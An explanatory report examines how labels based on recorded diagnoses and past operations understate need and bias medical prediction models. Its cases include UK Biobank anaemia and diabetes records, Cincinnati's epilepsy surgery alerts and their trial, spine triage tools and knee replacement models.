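In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 UK Biobank participants who had suitable primary care records. UK Biobank is a research project that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers from 2006 to 2010 and tested their blood whether or not a doctor had seen any reason to. Jeong and colleagues therefore had an independent measure of illness for nearly everyone they studied.

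They looked for results in the range that indicates diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia. For diabetes, this meant an HbA1c of at least 48 mmol/mol, and for anaemia, a haemoglobin level below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. For kidney disease, two blood markers had to indicate reduced function. They then checked whether each person had any earlier diagnosis or relevant treatment, including any the person had reported.

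| Blood result at enrolment | People with this result | No earlier record of the condition | Recorded within the next five years, among those with no earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 6,663 | 19% | 81% |
| Kidney disease range | 1,967 | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia range | 7,600 | 62% | 31% |

Lack of testing does not fully explain the gaps. Most people without a record had another test from their own doctor during follow-up. After a first abnormal result from their doctor's tests, 81% of the diabetes group had a diagnosis or prescription within a year, compared with 37% of the kidney group and 38% of the anaemia group. Many doctors had therefore seen an abnormal result without recording a condition.

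In some cases the doctor may have been right not to record anaemia. One blood test does not establish a chronic disease, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline result needs no diagnosis. When UK Biobank retested some participants a few years later, only 26% of those whose first result was in the anaemia range and who still had no recorded diagnosis were in that range again. Doctors were also more likely to record anaemia when it was severe. But even when haemoglobin was at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, only 54% of people without an earlier recorded diagnosis had one recorded within five years.

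### Who was missing from the records

Jeong and colleagues had blood tests for people with and without a diagnosis, so they could estimate how likely a person with an abnormal result was to have a record of the condition. This probability is the equivalent of treatment propensity for diagnoses, and it cannot be estimated from labels alone. They predicted it from information such as age, sex, doctor visits and prescriptions. For diabetes, the share with a record rose from 20% in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted probability to 98% in the tenth with the highest. Some of this difference arises because people visit doctors more often after a diagnosis.

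Records missed less anaemia in non-white and more deprived people, the opposite of what a developer might expect. Among participants with anaemia-range results, 57% of non-white people already had a record of anaemia at enrolment, compared with 36% of white people, as did 45% of the most deprived fifth and 34% of the least deprived. Among those without a record, non-white and more deprived people were also more likely to gain one within five years, by 14 and 11 percentage points respectively.

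More severe anaemia does not explain this, because the typical shortfall in haemoglobin was the same in each group. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease, which are more common in non-white participants, explain only a little of it, since removing those diagnoses reduced the difference from 14 points to 11. Jeong and colleagues could not determine the cause.

The other two conditions did not follow the same pattern. For diabetes, 75% of non-white people without an earlier record gained one within five years, compared with 82% of white people, though that difference could be due to chance. For kidney disease, the only clear difference was that people whose doctor had tested them in the year before enrolment were more likely to gain a record. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each condition and each group. Raising deprived groups' anaemia scores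 on the assumption that records always understate their illness would have made the error worse.

### What the faulty label cost

Jeong and colleagues also tested how these gaps affect a model. The task was *case finding*, which means choosing whom to test among people with no record of a condition. They trained gradient-boosting models on the same features but different labels, including the recorded diagnosis and the blood result. For each model, they then counted how many people with abnormal results were among the 10% with the highest scores.

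| Condition | Found per 1,000 tests, choosing at random | Model trained on recorded diagnoses | Model trained on blood results | Loss from using recorded diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 7.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% |
| Kidney disease | 3.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% |
| Anaemia | 30 | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% |

The models trained on recorded diagnoses found at least twice as many people as random testing, but about a quarter fewer than the models trained on blood results. This shortfall grew to 48% for anaemia when the researchers counted only haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, so borderline results do not explain it.

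Logistic regression gave similar losses for diabetes and anaemia but none for kidney disease, probably because the kidney model trained on blood results had only about 500 positive examples and fitted them poorly. When the researchers gave that model fewer features, the loss returned, and the model trained on the recorded label found 17% fewer people.

For diabetes, the model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of the non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes-range results, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. The two models found the same share of white participants with such results. Yet at enrolment, records of diabetes had been nearly as complete for non-white people with abnormal results (78%) as for white people (82%). A model trained on diagnosis records can therefore miss more cases in one group than in another even when the two groups have similar recording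 rates.

Even the blood test is an imperfect standard. Jeong and colleagues note that HbA1c may be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. If so, some of the additional people the second model found did not have diabetes. To find these additional people, the second model selected for testing 74% of all non-white participants without a record, while the other model selected 26%.

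Researchers often evaluate a model by checking who later gets a diagnosis, and Jeong and colleagues tested that method too. They trained another anaemia model to predict who would have the condition recorded within five years. When judged by those later records, this model had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the model trained on blood results. When judged by haemoglobin at enrolment, it had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on blood results. A developer who relied on later diagnoses would have chosen the model that was worse at finding people who were already anaemic. For diabetes, which doctors record quickly and almost completely, the two models were about equally good at detecting abnormal results at enrolment.

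Developers may not need to give every patient a blood test, which would be expensive. Jeong and colleagues repeated the training with blood results from a random 10% of participants. They compared a model trained directly on these results with a model that used the results to correct the scores from recorded diagnoses. The two models performed about equally well for diabetes and kidney disease, but direct training was better for anaemia.

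### From costs and diagnoses to operations

The mechanism behind these errors also applies to operations. In the data Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients for inpatient surgery, among other types of care. A label based on operations would probably have been biased in the same direction at that hospital.

The size and direction of the errors found in these studies do not generalize. In UK Biobank, the results for anaemia did not predict those for diabetes, even though both came from the same group of volunteers, who are healthier and less deprived than the British population. A developer cannot learn from these studies whether a model trained on knee replacements would miss a quarter of the people in need, or which people it would miss.

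Errors in a procedure label may often be larger than in a diagnosis label, because a diagnosis is only one of the steps before an operation. But a surgeon's decision to operate can reflect severity that a diagnosis code doesn't record.

Errors in procedure labels are also harder to measure. No blood test shows who would benefit from a knee replacement, so researchers need something closer to the Ontario survey, which included examinations and X-rays. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with chronic conditions because the hospital's records already contained them, but claims data don't show who would benefit from an operation. Patients can also make an informed decision to refuse an operation, which affects whether a procedure is recorded, while a person has diabetes whether or not they want treatment.

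Waiting longer for the label to appear helps only if most people who need the operation eventually receive it. Diabetes came close to meeting the equivalent requirement for a diagnosis, with 81% of initially unrecorded cases in the record after five years, but anaemia did not. Joint replacement may be more like anaemia, since about half of the people in the Swedish cohort who twice said they wanted surgery had still not had it after five years.

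## What happened when past epilepsy operations were used to find new candidates?

Few people who could benefit from epilepsy surgery ever have it, so waiting longer for an operation to be recorded would help even less than it does for joint replacement. Researchers in Cincinnati nevertheless trained a model on past epilepsy operations, used it to send alerts to doctors, and tested the alerts in a randomised trial.

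Epilepsy is a tendency to have repeated seizures, bursts of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Roughly one third of patients continue to have seizures despite taking medicine, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Doctors usually call the condition *drug-resistant* when seizures continue after adequate trials of two medicines. Wissel, Greiner and colleagues note in *Automated, machine learning–based alerts increase epilepsy surgery referrals* that medicines alone then have less than a 10% chance of stopping the seizures, while surgery has a chance of more than 60%. The surgery figure comes from patients whom specialists chose as good candidates, so the average drug-resistant patient could not expect the same. The main operation, *resective surgery*, removes the part of the brain where the seizures start.

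A patient first needs a *presurgical evaluation*, in which specialists use brain recordings and scans to find that part and decide whether a surgeon can safely remove it. International recommendations say this evaluation should ideally begin as soon as drug resistance is clear (Ramantani, 2026, *Pediatric epilepsy surgery*), but adults have had epilepsy for about two decades on average before it begins (Jehi, *Timing of referral to evaluate for epilepsy surgery*). Only 0.5% to 1.5% of patients have surgery within two years of meeting the criteria for it (Kanbar, Wissel and colleagues, 2022, *Implementation of Machine Learning Pipelines for Clinical Practice*). In North America, no more than 1% to 2% of patients who would benefit from surgery are referred to a surgeon (Cleveland Clinic, *Harnessing the Power of Neuroengineering and AI to Improve Epilepsy Surgery*).

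Not everyone with drug-resistant epilepsy is a good candidate for surgery, so these figures do not give the exact treatment propensity, but it must be very low. If only one drug-resistant patient in ten needed surgery and one in a hundred had it, nine out of ten people who needed it would be labeled 0.

### Who has epilepsy surgery

Rates of epilepsy surgery differ by race. In *Equity in Surgical Management of Refractory Epilepsy*, Nsaka, Morawo and Lekoubou Looti used the records of 1.33 million American adults with drug-resistant epilepsy from 2005 to 2025. Resective surgery appeared in the records of 1.7% of White patients, 1.1% of Black patients and 0.8% of Native American patients. Hispanic patients had almost the same rate as White patients, and Asian patients had a higher rate of about 2.0%. The researchers matched patients for age, sex and medicines, but not for whether their epilepsy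 was operable.

The pattern in children is slightly different. Practical Neurology's *Study Uncovers Significant Disparities in Surgical Treatment for Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (2023) describes a study of 18,292 children at 49 American hospitals. Both Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have surgery than non-Hispanic White children, and children on Medicaid were less likely to have it than those with private insurance.

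Berl, Wagner and Caraway (2026), in *Disparities across the pediatric epilepsy surgery journey*, looked for the steps at which these gaps arise among 1,309 children who had begun an evaluation. The children were more often White and privately insured than American children with epilepsy overall, so some of the gap arises before the evaluation. Doctors offered surgery to 84% of the 1,309 children, with no significant difference by race. Of the families offered surgery, 84% went ahead, and White patients were 1.88 times as likely as Black patients to do so (interval 1.14 to 3.04). If that figure is an odds ratio, as is usual in such studies, it would fit, for example, 85% of White patients and 75% of Black patients completing surgery.

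The equal rate of offers may hide unequal treatment. Children from historically marginalised groups were more likely to have a structural lesion, meaning a visible abnormality in the brain, and doctors offered surgery more often to children with a lesion, so these groups should have received offers at a higher rate. Berl and colleagues also found evidence that doctors were less likely to refer children from these groups when their MRI scan looked normal. These children may need clearer signs of operable disease before they are evaluated.

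Whether a child is recommended for surgery also depends on the hospital, so a model trained on one centre's operations learns that centre's recommendation practices. Caraway, McNamara and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in recommending epilepsy surgery across Level IV epilepsy centers*, studied 2,480 children evaluated at 29 specialist centres. The centres recommended against surgery, or did not recommend it, for 21% of them. Infrequent seizures and the lack of a structural cause made a recommendation less likely, as one would expect. But the odds of not getting a recommendation typically differed by a factor of 2.25 between two centres seeing otherwise similar children. A child with a 17% chance of no recommendation at one centre would have a 32% chance at the other.

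### How the Cincinnati system works

Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center has more than 6,400 patients with epilepsy and performs about 50 epilepsy operations a year. It has run its software since April 2016. Kanbar and colleagues describe the weekly routine.

Every Sunday, the software sorts patients into three groups: those who have had resective surgery, those who have been free of seizures for a year without surgery, and everyone else. It learns only from the first two groups. It extracts *n-grams* (phrases of one to three words) from their neurologists' notes and keeps those that best distinguish the operated patients from the seizure-free ones. For example, "no further seizures" might suggest the seizure-free group, and "failed third medication" the surgical group.

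The software then fits a *support vector machine*, a method for finding the boundary with the widest gap between two sets of examples. The boundary can be curved. A new patient's score depends on which side of the boundary their notes fall and how far they are from it.

Finally, the software scores patients in the third group who have had a seizure in the past year and no presurgical evaluation. If a high-scoring patient has an upcoming appointment, their clinician receives a message calling the patient "a possible candidate for epilepsy surgery". The clinician decides whether to refer the patient. The number of operated patients in the training data grew from 102 in April 2016 to 195 in October 2019.

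### What the choice of training patients fixes

The version that the Cincinnati researchers tested for bias in 2019 was trained on 1,097 notes on 443 patients, 175 who had surgery (label 1) and 268 who became seizure-free without it (label 0). The training data excluded people who still had seizures and had not had surgery. An ordinary procedure label would have given them all a 0, including those who needed an operation and never got one. Excluding them makes the 0s much more reliable, since a person whose seizures have stopped is unlikely to need brain surgery.

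A label of 1 still depends on access, because only patients who passed through referral, evaluation and consent can have one. In the worked example of groups A and B, 160 of the 250 severe patients in each group need surgery, but only 112 of them have it in A and 56 in B, so the scores are 0.448 and 0.224. If the developer drops the untreated patients who need surgery and keeps the 90 severe patients in each group who don't, the scores become 112/202, or 0.55, in A and 56/146, or 0.38, in B.

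The gap is narrower, but need is 64% in both groups. In general, if operations go only to people in need and everyone else stays in the training data, the odds that the model learns are

p/(1 − p) = s × n/(1 − n)

where n is the probability of need and s is the treatment propensity. Halving the propensity still halves the odds. The Cincinnati software does not use race as a feature, but, as an earlier section described, clinical notes can reveal it.

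Leaving out the middle group also means that the software is trained to tell operated patients from people whose seizures have stopped, but is then used to rank people who are all still having seizures. Phrases about continuing seizures would separate the training groups well but would be of little help in identifying which of the people being ranked have an operable form of epilepsy.

The test results fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.90 in cross-validation on the two training groups, but 0.79 when measured against the judgement of two epilepsy specialists who reviewed charts from the clinic to decide who was a candidate. Wissel and colleagues report a *positive predictive value* of 25% in that test, meaning that a quarter of the patients the software flagged were true candidates. Its sensitivity was 80%, with an interval from 29% to 99%, which is about what would result from finding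 four of five candidates. Expert review reflects surgical need more closely than a record of operations does, so this is a better test than most procedure-based models get, though a very small one.

### The 2019 test for racial bias

The Cincinnati researchers then tested whether the scores varied with patients' backgrounds. They scored 8,340 notes from 3,776 patients whose candidacy for surgery was unknown, and used linear regression to relate the scores to demographic and socioeconomic factors. Race, sex and primary language had no detectable association with the score (P > 0.35 for each). Scores were higher for adults, patients who had travelled farther, those with higher family incomes and those with public insurance. The researchers thought these differences reflected which patients other doctors had referred to the hospital.

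That is plausible for distance, which may indicate greater need because families are more likely to travel far to a specialist centre if their child's epilepsy is hard to treat. Income is more worrying because it could also reflect the ability to obtain a referral. Public insurance is harder to interpret, since it usually goes with low income but had the opposite association with the score. Some children qualify for it because of a disability, so it may partly indicate severe illness. A higher score does not mean faster treatment, however. In *Social Drivers of Health in Pediatric Epilepsy Surgery Access*, a study of 95 patients, those with public insurance took longer to reach surgery after drug resistance was established (74 months on average, compared with 37.7).

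Kanbar and colleagues conclude that race "did not bias" the software's scores. That conclusion is too strong, because their test compared scores between races without measuring who needed surgery. Suppose 10% of White patients and 15% of Black patients in the clinic are good candidates, because Black patients have to be sicker to be referred there. Equal average scores would then understate Black patients' need. Berl and colleagues' findings on lesions and normal scans suggest that this kind of selection happens, at least at the step after referral.

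The regression also adjusted for income, which could hide a racial difference in scores. If Black families in the area had lower incomes on average, and lower incomes went with lower scores, Black patients could have had lower scores overall even though race had no separate association with scores. Comparing averages can also miss differences in who triggers an alert, because only the highest-scoring patients do, and two groups with the same average can have different shares of patients at the top. People who never reached the clinic have no score, so the regression leaves them out.

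The result still makes a large racial difference in average scores unlikely among clinic patients with similar incomes and insurance. A developer would need independent judgements of which patients of each race are candidates for surgery to learn whether the software finds the same share of the people in need in each group.

### Later models with a different label

Later versions used more data and defined non-cases differently. In *Early identification of epilepsy surgery candidates* (2021), Ficker, Santel and colleagues built separate models for a children's centre and an adult centre. They counted all patients with no history of surgery as non-cases, whether or not their seizures had stopped. Including unoperated patients with uncontrolled seizures meant the models could learn what distinguishes them from operated patients, but it also brought back the false 0s that the first design avoided.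 Only 137 of 5,880 children (2.3%) and 56 of 7,604 adults (0.7%) were labelled 1.

The AUROC of the model for children rose from 0.76 two years before the presurgical evaluation to 0.93 by the time it began. The adult model's rose from 0.85 one year before to 0.95. Some of the rise probably reflects new scans and failed medicines. Some may also reflect how doctors wrote notes or ordered tests once they had started to consider surgery. Cincinnati Children's *Epilepsy Surgery Program* describes the tool as detecting subtle changes in a doctor's written language. The records of a good candidate whose doctor never considers surgery would lack those clues.

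Wissel, Greiner and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Machine Learning Algorithm*, describe a related model as producing "calibrated surgical candidacy scores". The scores were calibrated to the observed rate of surgery, so in a population where most candidates go untreated, they are far below the probability that a patient needs surgery. The model also used patient demographics as features. The 2019 test for bias covered a version that read only notes and had a different label, so its result can't be assumed to hold for the newer models.

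*Early Identification of Candidates for Epilepsy Surgery (2024)* tested such models on patients who visited the two centres between May 2019 and May 2020. By November 2020, 41 children and 23 adults had undergone resective surgery. The AUROC was 0.91 at both centres. The models first flagged these patients a median of 2.1 years before the operation, and an alert at that point could have saved a patient years of seizures.

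Only 8% of the children and 7% of the adults whom the models flagged had surgery. The rest could be false alarms or people who needed an operation and did not get one, and the surgical records can't distinguish between the two. The researchers reviewed the charts of patients without surgery to look for missed candidates, but the headline figures count every flagged patient without surgery as an error. Follow-up also ended in 2020, when hospitals postponed many planned operations, so a candidate whose surgery was delayed until 2021 counts as a non-case. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the algorithm can distinguish patients who "require resective surgery" from those who don't, although they measured only who had surgery.

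### A randomised trial of the alerts

The strongest evidence on the system's effects comes from a trial published in 2023 by Wissel and colleagues, which used the original design with seizure-free patients as non-cases. From April 2017 to April 2019, the software screened 4,858 patients at 14 of the hospital's clinic sites and flagged 284 (5.8%). The researchers randomly assigned the flagged patients, in a 2:1 ratio, to have their clinician receive an alert before the visit or to receive usual care. Sixteen patients in the usual-care group later moved to the alert group and are counted in both.

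| Outcome | Alert (204 patients) | No alert (96 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for presurgical evaluation | 20 (9.8%) | 3 (3.1%) |
| Completed the evaluation | 15 (7.4%) | 2 (2.1%) |
| Had epilepsy surgery | 9 (4.4%) | 0 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean one extra referral for about every 15 patients with an alert. After adjustment for age, visits and medicines, the referral rate was 3.21 times as high with an alert, but the confidence interval of 0.95 to 10.8 is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. The researchers reported one-sided p-values, which test only for an increase, and they acknowledge that two-sided values would have been above the usual 0.05 cut-off. They also changed the main analysis after the trial ended. They had planned to count referrals at the visit that followed the alert, but most came at later visits, so they counted those too.

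The surgery result is just as fragile. If a single patient without an alert had undergone surgery, the one-sided p-value would have risen from 0.03 to about 0.12. The trial also counted treatments such as a nerve stimulator as surgery, and five of the nine operations were not resective, although the software was trained only on resective surgery. The same clinicians saw patients in both groups, so an alert about one patient may have reminded them to refer another, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

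The alerts therefore probably increased referrals. Judith Dexheimer, one of the trial's leaders, says without qualification in Cincinnati Children's *How Machine Learning Provides Decision Support* that clinicians who receive the alerts are three times more likely to refer patients.

Most alerts did not lead to a referral. In the first year, clinicians declined to refer 109 patients after an alert and gave a reason for 107. They said 49 did not have drug-resistant epilepsy, which fits the concern that the software had learned to recognise continuing seizures better than need for surgery. Clinicians had postponed the decision for 40 patients, and 8 patients or families had declined. Nobody independently checked these reasons, so some of the postponed patients may have been good candidates who went on waiting. Fennig, Amir and colleagues (2026) later used a different type of software to search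 doctors' notes for candidates in *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models*.

### Who receives the extra referrals?

A model trained on a biased label can still help, because few candidates reach a surgeon and a tool that finds even some of the rest is likely to do better than usual care. The trial supports using past operations to find new candidates, at least at a specialist hospital where a clinician reviews every alert.

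Extra referrals may not be fair, even if every group gets more of them. In a hypothetical example, doctors refer 4% of candidates in group A and 2% in group B. An alert system that tripled both rates would raise them to 12% and 6%, and the gap would grow from 2 percentage points to 6.

The trial was too small to measure such an effect. Clinicians referred 18 of the 239 White patients whom the software flagged (7.5%) and 3 of the 29 Black patients (10.3%). With so few patients, the true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The comparison also covers only flagged patients, so it can't show whether the software missed more candidates in one group. To find that out, experts would have had to review at least a sample of the 4,574 patients it did not flag.

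A feedback loop like the one Chang and colleagues describe could also arise here. A patient who has surgery after an alert joins the operated group the following week, while a candidate whom the software misses and nobody refers never joins it.

Cincinnati Children's says it is now deploying the algorithm at other health centres and aims to test it in community hospitals. That could reach people before they get to a specialist clinic, the stage at which Berl and colleagues think efforts to make access fairer should concentrate. But doctors in community hospitals may seldom deal with epilepsy surgery, and a model trained on specialists' notes could give their patients low scores just because these doctors word their notes differently.

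## What do models of spine surgery and knee replacement predict?

Spine clinics usually want a model that reduces the number of patients sent to surgeons, whereas Cincinnati's epilepsy alerts are meant to increase it. Only a small share of the people whom doctors refer to a spine surgeon are candidates for an operation, and the queue delays those who are. A score that is too low can do more harm to a spine patient, who may be sent to a physiotherapist or a pain clinic instead of the surgeon they were waiting for. An epilepsy patient whom the software misses continues with the same care.

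### Four labels for spine surgery

Researchers at one Australian hospital tried to mirror surgeons' decisions by training a neural network to predict which patients with lower back complaints had surgery. They used the records of 483 patients seen between 2013 and 2019, and kept eight of 55 predictors suggested by earlier studies. The network classified 92.1% of patients correctly.

At a spine clinic in Edmonton, Canada, a nurse assesses everyone referred, and only people who might benefit from surgery see one of five neurosurgeons. Krebs, Nataraj and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a triage predictive model for access to a spinal surgeon*, used the clinic's final decision about each patient as the label. A surgical decision was more likely for patients who had leg pain as well as back pain, whose pain spread down a limb, or who had trouble walking. The wording of their MRI reports added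 nothing to the final model. The patients labelled as non-surgical probably include those whom the nurse did not send on. If so, the model has partly learned to copy the clinic's existing triage.

In *Improving Surgical Triage in Spine Clinic*, Broida, Schrum and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on intake questionnaires and, for 242 patients, MRI reports. Their label was whether the surgeon judged the patient a candidate for surgery. In *Addressing the Challenge of Spine Patient Triage*, Turcotte, Brennan and colleagues instead used whether the patient had surgery as the label. They studied a much larger group, all the new patients at one American spine clinic over 18 months.

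| Model | Patients | Meaning of a label of 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian hospital | 483 | The patient went on to have surgery | AUROC 0.90 |
| Krebs and colleagues | 398 (71 labelled 1) | The neurosurgeon and patient decided on surgery | R² 0.2 (0 is no fit, 1 is perfect) |
| Broida and colleagues | 1,663 (717 labelled 1) | The surgeon judged the patient a candidate within six months | AUROC 0.69 for the lower back, 0.82 for the neck |
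| Turcotte and colleagues | 5,886 (440 labelled 1) | The patient had surgery before the study ended | AUROC 0.75 |

Each model's AUROC measures how well its predictions match its own label, so the Australian model's AUROC, though the highest, does not show that it is the best at finding people who need surgery. Surgeons' decisions are easy to predict when they are consistent, whether or not they are good for patients. The Australian researchers accordingly present their result as evidence that a model can reproduce one centre's pattern of operating.

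The labels also depend on different steps in a patient's care. A surgeon can judge someone a candidate for an operation that never happens because the patient refuses, the insurer will not pay or the hospital has no free slot. Such a patient is a 1 under Broida and colleagues' label but a 0 under Turcotte and colleagues'. Both labels depend on which surgeon the patient saw. At the Chicago hospital that Pagadala and colleagues studied, one surgeon recommended knee replacement three times as often as another. All four samples leave out people without a referral.

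Another problem with Turcotte and colleagues' label is that it depends on when a patient first came to the clinic. They included patients who first came at any time from March 2021 to September 2022, and counted operations within the same period. Someone who arrived in the last month had only a few weeks to have surgery, so many of the 0s for later arrivals may just mean that the study ended before they had surgery.

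### Patients whom the models would turn away

Triage depends mainly on whether patients with low scores can safely be kept from the surgeon. Researchers measure this with the *negative predictive value*, the share of low-scoring patients whose label is 0. In Broida and colleagues' lower back group it was 80%, so the surgeon considered one in five of the patients the model would have screened out to be candidates for surgery. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the approach can reduce the number of nonsurgical patients "without losing many surgical candidates".

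Turcotte and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 96%, but a clinic that turned patients away at random would have reached 92.5%, because that share of their patients had no surgery. At the chosen threshold, their tool missed 176 of the 440 people who had an operation.

The tool gives patients 3.3 points for wanting to learn about spine surgery, 2.3 if their limb pain is worse than their back or neck pain, 2.0 for past spinal injections, 1.9 for difficulty walking a mile and 1.7 for being over 60. It classifies anyone with 4 or more points as a likely surgical patient. Among 65-year-olds with mostly back pain and no past injections, one who can walk a mile without difficulty and wants to learn about surgery scores 5.0 and meets the cutoff, while one who has difficulty walking a mile but does not want to learn about surgery scores 3.6 and falls below it.

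Interest in surgery may be a sign of severe pain, so including it may be reasonable. Including it also makes sense if the clinic wants to find people who would accept an operation. But interest depends on what patients have heard, as shown by the trial in which a video about arthritis treatment nearly doubled knee replacements among Black patients. Whether patients have had injections depends on access to care. Turcotte and colleagues found that the patients who had surgery were more likely to be white. Race is not one of the five questions, but the answers to some of them may differ by race.

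Krebs and colleagues also asked patients beforehand whether they would agree to surgery. The clinic decided on surgery for 20% of those who said yes and 9% of those who said no. Only 44 people said no, and the difference could be due to chance.

### From "underwent" to "requires"

Krebs and colleagues' abstract describes what the model predicts in four ways: "the need for surgery", "who underwent surgery", "surgical recommendations" and, in its conclusion, which patients "may require spine surgery". Turcotte and colleagues define their outcome as whether a patient underwent surgery, but describe patients above their threshold as "most likely to require surgery".

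These changes are easy to miss because each phrase is close to the one before it. They matter most for patients with low scores, who would have reason to ask why if told "patients like you rarely have surgery here" but might take "you are unlikely to require surgery" as a reason to stop looking for a surgeon.

Some practices already use software for this kind of triage. Becker's, in *Spine surgeons want fewer patients. AI may play a role in triage*, describes a practice in Dayton, Ohio, that has used an algorithm for about three years. When patients call, the software asks them questions and directs them to a clinician based on how severe their symptoms are. Michael Verdon, a surgeon there, says the clinic now handles twice as many patients and the number of operations has risen by about 10%. The Hospital for Special Surgery in New York has brought in the company Ema to provide AI agents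 for scheduling and triage.

It is unclear whether either system learned from past operations. Software can sort patients by symptoms without using a procedure label. Verdon's figures have no comparison group, and they don't show whether the extra operations helped anyone or whether the software turned away people who needed surgery. A practice that judges its triage by the number of operations uses the procedure label as its measure of success, even if its software never used that label.

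### Knee X-rays and the Osteoarthritis Initiative

Researchers can train knee models on public data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that began in 2004 and followed 4,796 Americans aged 45 to 79. Hill, Byrum and colleagues report in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* that 29% of participants had knee arthritis with symptoms at the start and 68% were at risk of it. Participants had regular X-rays and answered questions about pain in each knee, and the study recorded who had a knee replaced. A researcher can therefore train a model to predict either pain or surgery from the same X-rays.

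*Prediction of Total Knee Replacement and Diagnosis of Osteoarthritis* (2020), from a group at New York University, used surgery as its prediction target. It compared people who had a knee replaced with similar people who did not. Its neural network predicted replacement within nine years from X-rays taken at the start of the study, with an AUROC of 0.87. Health Imaging's *AI model ‘cuts out the middleman’ to predict knee replacement risk* said the model could better predict "those who will need the procedure".

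The same group later added a constraint to its models. Rajamohan, Kijowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Progressive Risk Formulation for Enhanced Deep Learning based Total Knee Replacement*, reason that arthritis rarely improves, so a knee's risk should never fall from one scan to the next. They calculate the risk at the second scan as

risk₂ = 1 − (1 − risk₁)(1 − a)

where a is the extra risk, between 0 and 1, that a network estimates from the second scan. If the first scan gives a risk of 0.30 and a is 0.20, the new risk is 1 − 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.44.

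This assumption is reasonable for joint damage but less so for surgery, because a patient can lose their insurance, change their mind or become too ill for an operation. The paper describes its models as predicting whether a patient "will undergo" a replacement, but its equations define the event as one in which a replacement "is needed".

For replacement within one year, the best version had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary network. Some of this improvement may come from the order of the scans. In the one-year task, nearly all the 1s were second scans, because the researchers chose the last available scan before each operation. By a rough calculation from the sample size, ranking every second scan above every first scan, without using the images, would give an AUROC of about 0.8. The advantage over the ordinary network nearly disappeared for replacement within four years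 (0.86 compared with 0.85), where more first scans counted as 1s. In a separate American dataset, the best version's one-year AUROC was 0.77.

How the researchers chose patients also limits what an auditor could learn. They paired each person who had a knee replacement with someone who had not, of the same age, sex and ethnicity and with a similar body mass index. Half of the people in every ethnic group therefore had surgery, so an auditor would find no difference between the groups' surgery rates in this dataset, however unequal access was outside it. Because of the pairing, the model can't predict surgery more accurately by recognising race alone, but the patients who had surgery can still differ from those who did not in income, insurance and willingness to have it.

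### How much of the signal is joint damage?

Much of what these image models detect must be joint damage. Radiologists rate this damage with the *Kellgren–Lawrence grade*, which runs from 0 for a normal knee to 4 for severe arthritis. When Rajamohan and colleagues compared only knees with the same grade, their best model's four-year AUROC fell from 0.86 to about 0.7 for grades 2 to 4. Much of the model's performance therefore comes from separating mild from severe arthritis, which radiologists can already do with the standard grade.

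Surgeons use X-rays to decide whether to operate. If they are more willing to operate when damage is visible, a network that reads the X-ray will predict their decisions well, even for patients whose pain the X-ray does not explain. A high AUROC would then partly reflect how much surgeons rely on the image.

Models without images also predict surgery fairly well. *Predicting Total Knee Replacement in Knee Osteoarthritis Using a Machine-Learning–Guided Approach* (Blanco, Oreiro and colleagues, 2025) used clinical, genetic and lifestyle information on 3,790 participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The final model had an AUROC of 0.77. It did better in knees with little or no visible damage (0.83) than in those with more (0.72), although few people in the first group had surgery. A model in *Deep learning predicts total knee replacement from magnetic resonance images* (2020) combined MRI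 scans with clinical and demographic information. Its AUROC was also higher in patients without arthritis (0.94) than overall (0.83). The radiology news site AuntMinnie covered that study under a headline about predicting the "need" for a replacement.

These results do not prove that the models detect access to care, because age, weight and past injuries also affect who later develops arthritis. But some predictors could reflect either arthritis risk or other influences on who has surgery. Blanco and colleagues found that people who followed a Mediterranean diet more closely were less likely to have a replacement. The diet might protect joints, or people who follow it might differ in other ways that affect whether they have surgery.

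An X-ray can also contain information that has nothing to do with the knee. Dartmouth Health reports that researchers trained networks on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, because the networks had picked up patterns that happened to correlate with these habits. A network trained to predict knee replacement could use such patterns too. For example, if one study site performs more knee replacements than another, any trace of the site in the image helps to predict who had the operation.

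Willingness is harder to see in an image, but *Determinants of patient preferences for total knee replacement* cites evidence that it strongly predicts how soon people have their first joint replacement. Differences in willingness would limit a model's AUROC even if the model measured joint damage perfectly. Studying people who have already had one knee replaced can reduce the influence of these differences. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (Salman, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses X-rays to predict replacement of the other knee in such patients. They have all reached a surgeon and accepted an operation, so a label of 0 is less likely to result from a missing referral. A bad experience with the first replacement could still make someone unwilling to have a second.

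No study has measured how much of the AUROC reflects damage, willingness to have surgery and access to it, and the labels alone are not enough to separate them. A study by Hassan Ghomrawi and colleagues gives an idea of how much surgery and need can differ. It followed two large groups of people with knee arthritis and used appropriateness criteria to judge the timing of surgery. According to Physician's Weekly, 8% of the knees they classified had a timely replacement, 9% had a premature one, and 83% were potentially appropriate for a replacement but did not have one. Black participants were more likely to be in the last group.

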